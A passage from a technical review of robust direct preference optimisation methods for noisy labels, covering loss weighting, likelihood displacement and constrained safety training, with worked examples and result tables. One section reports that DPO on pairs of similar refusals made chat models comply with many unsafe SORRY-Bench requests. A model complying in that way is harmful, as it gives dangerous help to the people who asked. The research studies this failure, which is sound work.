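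Conservative DPO lowers every pair's gradient weight by $\varepsilon$, and the noise-corrected loss raises every weight by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so neither method targets suspicious pairs. Subtracting the same amount from every weight reduces the small weights of easy pairs proportionally more, so conservative DPO increases the worst pair's share of the total.

The methods also have opposite effects on confidence. The conservative loss is smallest at a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so it discourages larger margins. The noise-corrected loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no lower limit. A model flexible enough to memorise its training pairs could therefore increase their margins indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming a limit on the size of the model's parameters.

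Their theory also shows that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed, reaching the same guaranteed quality takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times at 40%. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, they reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the noise-corrected loss, the same as for DPO on clean labels. The task favours the correction, because the reversals were random and the clean labels came from a sentiment classifier, with near-ties removed.

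### Influence that returns to zero

In ordinary DPO, the most extreme errors have the most influence, but that influence is bounded. In robust statistics, a method is called redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as the observation becomes more extreme.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, designed Hölder-DPO to have this property. Its objective is

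$$-\frac{1+\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)^{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)^{1+\gamma},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ discounts misordered pairs more strongly. Differentiating gives each pair a gradient weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^2$. At the default of $\gamma = 2$, this is largest at a margin of zero and equal for margins of $m$ and $-m$. Training therefore concentrates on undecided pairs and neglects those with large margins in either direction.

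The table shows how each method divides the gradient weight in the ten-pair example. The exact noisy likelihood gives the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$, which follows directly from the assumption that labels are reversed at random. Conservative DPO minimises an upper bound on this loss.

| Loss | Eight easy pairs | Ninth pair | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-robust DPO, $t = 1$ | 5% | 4% | 91% |
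| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 32% | 25% | 43% |
| Ordinary DPO | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Noise-corrected, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Exact noisy likelihood, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 75% | 25% | 0.4% |

The formula for Dr. DPO suggests that it is redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues state that neither it nor any other earlier variant of DPO is. Its gradient weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\sigma(-m)$, which goes to zero as the margin falls. Very small batches are an exception because Dr. DPO rescales the weights to average one, so a pair alone in its batch would keep its full DPO weight.

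Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many pairs are mislabelled and flag the likely ones. If mislabelled pairs have almost no effect on the objective, the model effectively fits only the clean share of the data. An extra scale factor in the objective estimates that share, and the method then flags the pairs with the lowest probability, up to the estimated number of errors. This depends on "tail contamination", the assumption that a correct model would give every mislabelled pair a probability close to zero. The assumption is reasonable when annotators make mistakes on obvious cases, but it fails when the two responses are almost equally good.

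On the film-review task with 40% of labels reversed, Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 2$ estimated an error rate of 24%. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% were real errors, so it found a little over half of the reversed labels. At $\gamma = 6$ it estimated an error rate of 41%, and 83% of the flagged pairs were real errors, so it found about 86% of the reversed labels. On a multilingual dialogue task, also with 40% of labels reversed, its win rate with an 8-billion-parameter model was 63.1%, compared with 60.6% for Dr. DPO, 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for the noise-corrected loss.

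The method estimated that about 25% of labels in the original HH-RLHF data were wrong. This estimate should be treated with caution, because the one for the film reviews ranged from 24% to 44% depending on $\gamma$. Fujisawa and colleagues also inspected some of the flagged pairs. In many, the prompt asked for information that a model should refuse to give, and both responses gave it. Such pairs are closer to ties between two bad answers than to clear labelling mistakes. Even so, removing the flagged pairs raised the win rates of all the methods they tested, and ordinary DPO on the filtered data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

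### Uncertainty about each label

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, needs more information than a single label. For each pair it takes an estimate $q$ of the probability that a judge would prefer the response labelled as better. It then assumes the least favourable probability $p$ within a set distance of the estimate:

$$\max_{p}\; \big[p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad (p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q).$$

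The solution moves $p$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ in whichever direction raises the loss, while keeping $p$ between 0 and 1. Because $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, this amounts to adding a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ times the size of the margin. At $\rho = 0.1$, the best margin falls from 2.2 to 1.4 for a pair with $q = 0.9$, and from 0.4 to zero for a pair with $q = 0.6$, so the model learns no preference from the second pair.

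DPO-PRO thus limits the model's confidence on disputed pairs instead of giving less weight to high losses. If $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary DPO, so it offers no protection against a wrong label that every judge supports.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They took each probability $q$ from a reward model and added noise by mixing it with $1-q$. The table shows the share of prompts on which the same reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response.

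| Method | No noise | 30% reversal | 60% reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The DPO-PRO paper states that its method outperforms the others at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% reversal both DPO and Dr. DPO scored higher. The clearest gain is at 60% reversal. Most training pairs then favour the worse response, so a method that learns less from them will do less harm, whether or not it can recognise errors.

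In a second task, a model wrote rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. When 30% of the preference labels were reversed, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% to 63.9%, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. A 29-point rise after corrupting the labels is hard to explain unless the measurements vary widely.

### A reliability weight for every pair

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how far to trust each label during training. Every pair has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of the label in the data becomes

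$$w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

When $w_i = 1$, the pair's loss is the ordinary DPO loss. When $w_i = 0.5$, the pair has no effect on training, and when $w_i = 0$, the model is trained on the pair with its label reversed. Setting every weight to 0.9 would give the exact noisy likelihood in the table of gradient shares.

Without a cost for distrusting labels, the model could explain away every pair that it misorders. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on $u_i = -\log w_i$:

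$$\varrho(u) = \lambda u - \frac{u^2}{2a} \;\text{ up to } u = a\lambda, \quad \text{then constant at } \frac{a\lambda^2}{2}.$$

The penalty for lowering a pair's weight rises steeply at first, so a pair that only mildly contradicts the model keeps a weight of exactly 1. The penalty then levels off and stays finite, so a pair that strongly contradicts the model can have its weight reduced to zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights with a formula and updating the model. The formula uses margins divided by their typical spread, because otherwise the method would lower the weights of more and more pairs as margins grew.

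The method assumes that most labels are right and that the initial DPO model has learned roughly the right pattern. In simulations with a simple linear model, where only clear-cut pairs had their labels reversed, the method flagged 95% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the correct ones.

Finding errors was much harder with a real language model. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with up to 30% of the labels reversed. The method flagged 30% to 31% of the wrong labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At the settings used, it could reduce a pair's influence but never reversed a label. The theoretical guarantees do not cover these settings. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, judged by a reward model and averaged over three seeds.

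| Method | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every noise level, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true noise rate. This fits the calculation above, in which conservative DPO increases the worst pair's share of the gradient.

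PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, compares each pair's margin with the running average and uses the result to mix three losses: the DPO loss, the loss on the reversed label, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Luo and colleagues applied its formula to the trained models. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, the same percentages of its correction fell on wrong labels, as would happen if it corrected pairs at random. Yet its win rates matched those of reliability weighting, for which the share was 26% to 51%. Both methods also beat clean-label DPO when no labels had been reversed. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from restraining the model in general rather than from identifying errors.

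### Telling a wrong label from a hard pair

Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO compute a pair's weight from its margin, which also determines its loss. If a mislabelled pair and a hard but correct one both have a loss of 3.5, they get the same weight. Further training does not reliably separate them, because a hard pair with a low weight has little influence on the model, so its loss stays high and it still looks mislabelled.

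Even a model that predicted exactly how often people would prefer each response could not identify every wrong label. If 5% of a dataset's labels were reversed at random, then on pairs where judges agree nine times out of ten, 14% of labels would go against the majority, but only about a third of these would be reversals. The rest would correctly record a minority judgement. On pairs where judges agree 99 times out of 100, 84% of the contrary labels would be reversals. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that, with one annotation per pair, recovering all the reversals among $n$ pairs requires true margins of about $\log n$, or 9.9 for their dataset, and preferences that one-sided are probably rare.

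Errors that follow a pattern are even harder to deal with. If annotators often choose the longer response when it is worse, the initial model may learn to prefer length and then treat the correct labels as mistakes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a patterned minority of wrong labels can lead DPO to a wrong solution, and that their method would then stay close to it.

Several kinds of additional evidence can help:

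- **Repeated annotation.** If each of five annotators independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of pairs. A persistent split between annotators suggests real disagreement, which Zou and colleagues treat as variation in what people want and not as noise. Luo and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, intermediate levels of reliability cannot be estimated from a single annotation.
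- **A second model.** A reward model trained on other data can check suspicious labels, but only if it makes different mistakes. Where it disagrees with the DPO model, as Deng and colleagues found, either could be right.
- **Features of the pair.** *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own probability of reversal. The gradient is zero when that probability is one half and changes direction above it. Luo and colleagues note that the method predicts this probability from measured features of the pair, so it is only as reliable as the prediction.
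- **An estimated error rate.** If a careful audit finds that 5% of labels are wrong but 12% of pairs have high losses, at least 7% of pairs must have high losses for another reason. The rate limits how many pairs to distrust without identifying them.

For Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of a suspect group of pairs and trained again. This test can show whether most of the group is mislabelled, but it can't identify which pairs are.

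### What should happen to the maximum loss

Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO should often raise the maximum loss on the training set, because by design they leave the worst pairs unfitted. Their effect on held-out data should depend on whether the labels are clean.

If the held-out set contains wrong labels, better training can raise the maximum loss. For example, if 5% of a test set's labels are reversed, two models can both order every pair correctly, one with a margin of 4 in favour of each true preference and the other with a margin of 2.2. Their average losses are almost the same, at 0.218 and 0.215, but the first model's maximum loss is 4.02 and the second's is 2.31, because the first is more confident in the true preference on the mislabelled pairs.

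Giving less weight to high-loss training pairs could raise or lower the maximum loss on clean held-out pairs. The maximum should fall if wrong training labels had been teaching the model bad judgements on similar pairs, and rise if the down-weighted pairs were correct examples of a rare kind that the model then learned too little about. Conservative DPO and DPO-PRO are more likely to lower the maximum on both sorts of data, because they discourage large margins. The noise-corrected loss encourages large margins, so it may raise the maximum.

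These are predictions from the formulas. The main comparisons of these methods report win rates, rewards and accuracy, but not the maximum loss or CVaR on held-out pairs. Measuring the maximum loss with clean labels and with any chosen share of them reversed would take little extra work. Reversing a label changes the loss from $\ell$ to $\ell + m$, so one set of held-out pairs with carefully checked labels is enough for both.

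## Whether lower worst-case losses lead to better worst-case outputs

The DPO loss is computed on two fixed responses, while a deployed model writes new ones. Limiting a pair's loss sets a minimum difference between the preferred response's gain in log-probability and the rejected response's gain. It does not limit either gain alone, so both responses can become less likely and lose probability to texts outside the pair. Ramirez and colleagues lowered the worst held-out losses but did not generate any text with their models. The evidence about outputs comes from other experiments, none of which limited the DPO loss itself.

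### Tails over pairs, prompts and outputs

"Worst case" has three meanings in this research. It can refer to the preference pairs with the highest losses (the tail over pairs), the prompts on which a model's responses are worst on average (the tail over prompts), or the worst individual responses among many sampled from a model (the tail over outputs).

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of writing a harmful response to each of 100 prompts, while model B always writes one for a single prompt and never for the other 99.

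| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all responses | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful share on the worst prompt | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of a harmful response in 100 tries at a typical prompt | 63% | 0% |

A test with one response per prompt would find about one harmful response from either model, so the results would not distinguish them. Ten responses per prompt would show that model B's failures all come from the same prompt. The tail of the losses over preference pairs might be the same for both models, because the training data might not contain any of the harmful responses.

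### When the preferred response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments used a single training pair whose responses were one token each. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average largest fall during training.

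| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None (other spellings of "yes" gained) |

With one pair and one token per response, neither interference between pairs nor shared wording can explain these falls. The cause that Razin and colleagues identify is the way a language model represents tokens. The model scores each possible next token $z$ by the inner product of its internal state with a vector $W_z$. DPO moves the state in the direction that separates the preferred token from the rejected one, and this changes the log-probability of every other token at a rate proportional to

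$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle,$$

apart from a term that is the same for all of them. Tokens that lie in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ gain, whatever they mean.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes", as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the three tokens lie on a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is towards agreement, and "Yes" lies furthest along it. Suppose also that the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", and that training moves the state by 3 units in this direction while the token vectors stay fixed. The probability of "Yes" then rises to 98%, and that of "No" falls to 2%. The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by 3, so the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ has improved from 0.693 to 0.55.

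For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A pair's score is high when the model represents the two responses in similar ways, and it tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. To test the score, the pairs in UltraFeedback and a second dataset were ranked by it, and a separate model was trained on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The preferred responses fell further in log-probability as the score increased, but rose for the pairs with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final internal states, did not predict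 the drop in log-probability.

Near-ties can have very high losses, as the translation experiment showed. If they also have similar representations, a worst-case objective, which gives more weight to the highest losses, would concentrate on pairs prone to displacement. This is an inference, because the displacement experiments minimised only average losses.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

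The most serious case of displacement came from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

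In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs lowered the loss, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal such as helpfulness, so a trade-off with safety cannot explain the result. As in the "No" and "Never" case, a model that learns to prefer one refusal to another can end up complying.

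Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall, although refusals rose less than with filtering. Selective DPO might not prevent it, because a pair of near-identical refusals could have an ordinary held-out loss and stay in the training set.

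DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless there. Displacement is more likely to do harm in safety training, because an already cautious model produces many pairs of similar refusals.

### What decides the direction of the change

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate how one gradient step on a pair changes the probability of its preferred response. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and let $\eta$ be the step size. To a first approximation, the change is

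$$\Delta \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\big[\lVert a_w \rVert^2 - a_w \cdot a_l\big].$$

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever $a_w \cdot a_l$ exceeds $\lVert a_w \rVert^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, only scales this change by a positive factor. A multiplier or a worst-case weight would do the same, so giving the pair more weight speeds up the change without reversing it.

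Jian and colleagues also state that the preferred response's probability always changes more favourably than the rejected one's, but their formulas guarantee this only for log-probabilities. In the three-token example, the probability of the preferred response, "No", fell by 83 percentage points and that of the rejected response, "Never", fell by 5, even though the margin grew.

They argue that the lost probability tends to go to whichever response was already the most likely. To illustrate this, they asked a small Qwen model for the product of 11 and 12 and collected 500 answers. They used five correct answers as preferred responses and five wrong ones as rejected responses, but left the model's most likely answer out of the training data. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. DPO can therefore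 reinforce an error if the model's most likely answer is wrong and appears in no training pair. This tendency cannot explain every case, because in the one-token experiments the preferred token was itself the most likely, with a probability of at least 0.65, and the lost probability went elsewhere.

Their remedy combines supervised fine-tuning with DPO and penalises pairs where $\lVert a_l \rVert$ is larger than $\lVert a_w \rVert$. If the preferred response has the larger gradient, $a_w \cdot a_l$ cannot exceed $\lVert a_w \rVert^2$, so a step on the pair cannot make that response less likely, although steps on other pairs still can. They report better accuracy on reasoning tasks than with standard DPO.

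### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A positive margin also does not mean that the model considers the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The margin measures change from the reference model, which may have favoured the rejected response heavily. If the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability higher by $c$, the trained model puts the pair in the right order only when $m > \beta c$, or equivalently when

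$$\ell < \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta c}\right).$$

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response, $c$ | Margin needed at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.0025 |

Keeping every pair's loss at or below 0.5 would therefore guarantee the right order only for pairs where the reference model's lead for the rejected response was below 4.3.

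Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. They conclude that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. Comparing probabilities is a stricter test than the "reward accuracy" in many DPO experiments, which counts every pair with a positive margin as correct. It is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a long response has a lower log-probability than a short one even when the long one is better.

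### Penalising drift token by token

One response to displacement is to restrain how far the model moves from the reference model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, do this at every token. At each position in a response, their method, Ra-DPO, compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $z$, and adds up

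$$D(y) = \sum_t \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $\Phi$ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If $\Phi$ were the ordinary mean, $D$ would be a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which an earlier method called TDPO uses. A risk measure lets the method respond to the shape of the distribution of drift as well as to its average. Ra-DPO then subtracts $\beta\,[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]$ from the DPO margin.

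In experiments with GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models, Ra-DPO drifted less from the reference model than TDPO did and usually matched or exceeded its reward accuracy. On AlpacaEval, the two versions of Ra-DPO had length-corrected win rates of 53.9% and 55.7%, compared with 53.0% and 52.2% for the corresponding versions of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from measuring drift token by token, while the risk measure added 0.9 points in one version and 3.5 in the other.

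"Risk" here means the risk of departing from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues reason that a large departure usually damages abilities the model already had. This is plausible, but it has little bearing on outputs that were already bad. Their main results cover drift, reward accuracy and average win rate, but not the worst responses.

### An average objective with a limit on every example

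Hounie and colleagues come closer to linking the tail of a loss with behaviour, because they limit the probabilities of particular responses and then examine what the model does. Their method combines the limits of feasible learning with an average objective $\ell_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{0,i}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

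The two losses can measure different things. In the safety experiment, the objective keeps the model close to a helpful model, and the constraints require it to refuse every unsafe prompt.

Ordinary multipliers can fail on such a problem because a neural network's loss is not convex. Suppose training can reach only three models. Model P breaks the limit by 1, model Q meets it with 1 to spare, and model R meets it exactly. R is the right choice because P is not allowed and R has a better objective value than Q.

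| Model | Objective | Amount over the limit | Total with $\lambda = 2$ | Total with $\lambda = 2$, $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | −1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With an ordinary multiplier $\lambda$, the totals are $\lambda$ for P, $4 - \lambda$ for Q and 3 for R. R can have the lowest total only if $\lambda$ is at least 3 and at most 1, so no multiplier selects it. The augmented Lagrangian replaces the multiplier term with

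$$\rho\,\max\left(0,\; \ell_i - \epsilon + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\rho}\right)^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\rho}.$$

Where the maximum is positive, this equals the ordinary term plus $\rho(\ell_i - \epsilon)^2$. The squared term raises P's total, and the cut-off at zero limits how much losses below $\epsilon$ can reduce Q's total, so R now has the lowest total. Hounie and colleagues prove that the relaxed version of the problem, described next, has no such gap under mild conditions, provided that the optimisation finds the best model for each set of multipliers, which gradient descent on a language model does not guarantee.

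As in resilient feasible learning, the relaxed version lets an example exceed its limit by $u_i$ at a cost of $\kappa u_i^2$. The best slack is

$$u_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + 2\rho(\ell_i - \epsilon)\big)}{2(\rho + \kappa)}.$$

A large $\kappa$ keeps the limits nearly strict, while a small one allows violations on the examples where compliance would worsen the average objective most. Resilient feasible learning has no average objective, so its slack depends only on how hard the limits are to meet.

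### The tail of the violations

The experiments covered three tasks. In passage re-ranking, a model scores ten passages for a search query. The limit requires the one relevant passage to outscore the others by a set amount, and the objective favours short passages. In tool calling, a model must call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it cannot answer, or answer directly. The limits set a minimum log-probability per token for the right behaviour and a maximum for the wrong ones. In the safety task, the limits set a minimum log-probability per token for refusing each unsafe prompt and a maximum for refusing each safe one.

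Hounie and colleagues compared a limit on each example with a limit on the average, which uses one multiplier for the whole dataset. In the table, CVaR is the mean violation on the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better for both measures.

| Task | CVaR, average limit | CVaR, per-example limits | Objective, average limit | Objective, per-example limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 120 ± 23 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 42 ± 2 | 8.2 ± 0.02 |
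| Tool calling | 18 ± 2 | 9.4 ± 0.8 | 7 ± 1 | 7.5 ± 0.5 |
| Safety | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.002 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |

Per-example limits shortened the held-out tail in all three tasks. In the safety task, a shortfall of 0.31 per token makes a ten-token refusal about 22 times less likely than the limit requires, while a shortfall of 0.09 makes it 2.5 times less likely. The paper states that the objective improved in every task, but in tool calling it was slightly worse with per-example limits (7.5 against 7), though well within the reported spread.

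A stricter average limit might seem to be a simpler way to shorten the tail. It did not work in re-ranking, as the next table shows. The surplus is how far the average query exceeded the requirement, and the shortfall is the CVaR of the violations. Ranking quality is the mean of one divided by the relevant passage's position, so 1 is perfect. (These figures come from a fuller list of runs and differ a little from the summary above.)

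| Method | Average surplus | Shortfall, worst 5% | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit of 50 | 59 | 112 | 0.51 |
| Average limit of 75 | 91 | 138 | 0.59 |
| Average limit of 100 | 155 | 145 | 0.64 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 74 | 224 | 0.39 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 185 | 21 | 0.62 |
| Per-example limit of 3 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.74 |

Under an average limit, a surplus on easy queries can offset a shortfall on hard ones. When the limit became stricter, the model met it by increasing its lead on queries it already ranked correctly. It could do this without reordering any passages because the scores have no fixed scale. Doubling every score doubles both the average lead and the shortfall on every query in the wrong order.

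The lack of a fixed scale also exaggerates the headline fiftyfold improvement. The model with per-example limits had an average surplus of about 4 points, compared with 155 under the strictest average limit, so its violations would have been smaller even with the same share of queries in the wrong order. Ranking quality is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on scale. It rose from 0.64 to 0.74, about the same as a model trained only for relevance, which is a real but much smaller improvement.

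Raising the weight of the fixed penalty from 0.1 to 10 cut the shortfall from 224 to 21, although Hounie and colleagues write that larger penalties do not reduce large violations. Ranking quality with fixed penalties stayed well below that with per-example limits.

### What the models did

In the safety task, the shorter tail came with refusal of nearly all unsafe prompts and a smaller drop in helpfulness. The starting model was Llama-7B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-5.1 compared each new model's responses to ordinary requests with the starting model's, so a length-corrected win rate of 50% means no change. Safe-DPO is a variant of DPO for data with safety labels.

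| Method | Win rate | Refused unsafe prompts | Classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Safe-DPO, strongest setting | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average limit, strict | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Average limit, looser | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Per-example limits | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, $\kappa = 20$ | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, $\kappa = 5$ | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

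Per-example limits lowered the win rate by 5 points, and the strict average limit lowered it by 9. The paper also applies the 9-point figure to its baselines, but Safe-DPO never reached full refusal, so only two runs can be compared at equal safety. With about 800 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of nearly 2 points, so the 3.8-point gap between the runs is suggestive at best. The paper attributes the gap to greater drift from the starting model under the average limit, but its figures for that drift conflict. One table gives a divergence of 5 under the average limit and 0.2 under per-example limits, while another gives 0.17 and 0.15.

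The larger advantage of per-example limits may be consistency. In a separate summary, the share of harmless responses was 96 ± 2% with per-example limits and 78 ± 30% with the strict average limit. An average limit can evidently produce a safe model, but did not do so reliably.

The link between loss and behaviour is unusually direct in this experiment because the limit applies to the absolute probability of a refusal. If a ten-token refusal has a log-probability of at least −0.1 per token, the model writes exactly that refusal at least 37% of the time. A limit on the DPO loss gives no such guarantee, because it constrains only the difference between how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change from the reference model. The test also favoured the method by counting a response as a refusal if it opened with one of a few stock phrases similar to the canonical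 refusals in the training data. The harmlessness classifier is a more independent check, and it flagged about 3% of the responses to a different set of prompts.

These results concern the tail over prompts more than the tail over outputs. The test set had 600 held-out unsafe prompts, so a refusal rate of 99.8% means one failure. With one response per prompt, this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%, which would matter for a model that receives millions of unsafe requests.

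In tool calling, the worst case can also be measured as the type of request a model handles worst. For Llama 3.2 1B, this was requests that needed a follow-up question. With an average limit, its F1 score on them (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 60% and varied by 12 points between seeds. With per-example limits, the score rose to 77%, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO, and the model wrongly answered without a tool on 0.2% of prompts, compared with 5.3% for DPO. The average over the three types was still slightly higher with CPO, a method that adds a supervised term to a preference loss, at 80% against 79%. But the test was multiple choice, so the model's "behaviour" was whichever of four prepared answers it gave the highest probability, not an answer it wrote itself.

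In the same experiment, SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference model, made both the right and the wrong responses less likely. Per-example limits avoided this displacement of the right responses by setting a separate floor on their likelihood.

Hounie and colleagues also report two failures that bear closely on DPO. On one safety dataset, per-example limits changed the distribution of training losses but barely changed the distribution of test losses. On the cleaned Orca pairs, the dataset that Ramirez and colleagues used, they trained Llama 2 7B with per-example limits and with SimPO. Training with the limits led the model to order 5% more of the training pairs correctly, but the two methods ordered the same number of test pairs correctly, even though their loss distributions differed. On these data, then, changing the shape of the loss distribution does not necessarily change which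 responses the model favours, and is even less certain to change what it writes. All the models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Judging the worst prompts by what the model writes

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, use the models' own responses to measure the tail over prompts. Their method builds on a form of preference learning that treats training as a game between two copies of a model. Both copies respond to the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. Standard methods maximise the average payoff, while theirs replaces the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure, either CVaR or an exponential tilt.

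Suppose one response has a 60% chance of beating each of the opponent's responses, while another always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. Both have an average payoff of 0.6. On the worst quarter of the opponent's responses, the first still averages 0.6 but the second averages zero, so a risk-sensitive player chooses the first. The training loss is a version of IPO's squared loss with these risk-adjusted payoffs as targets.

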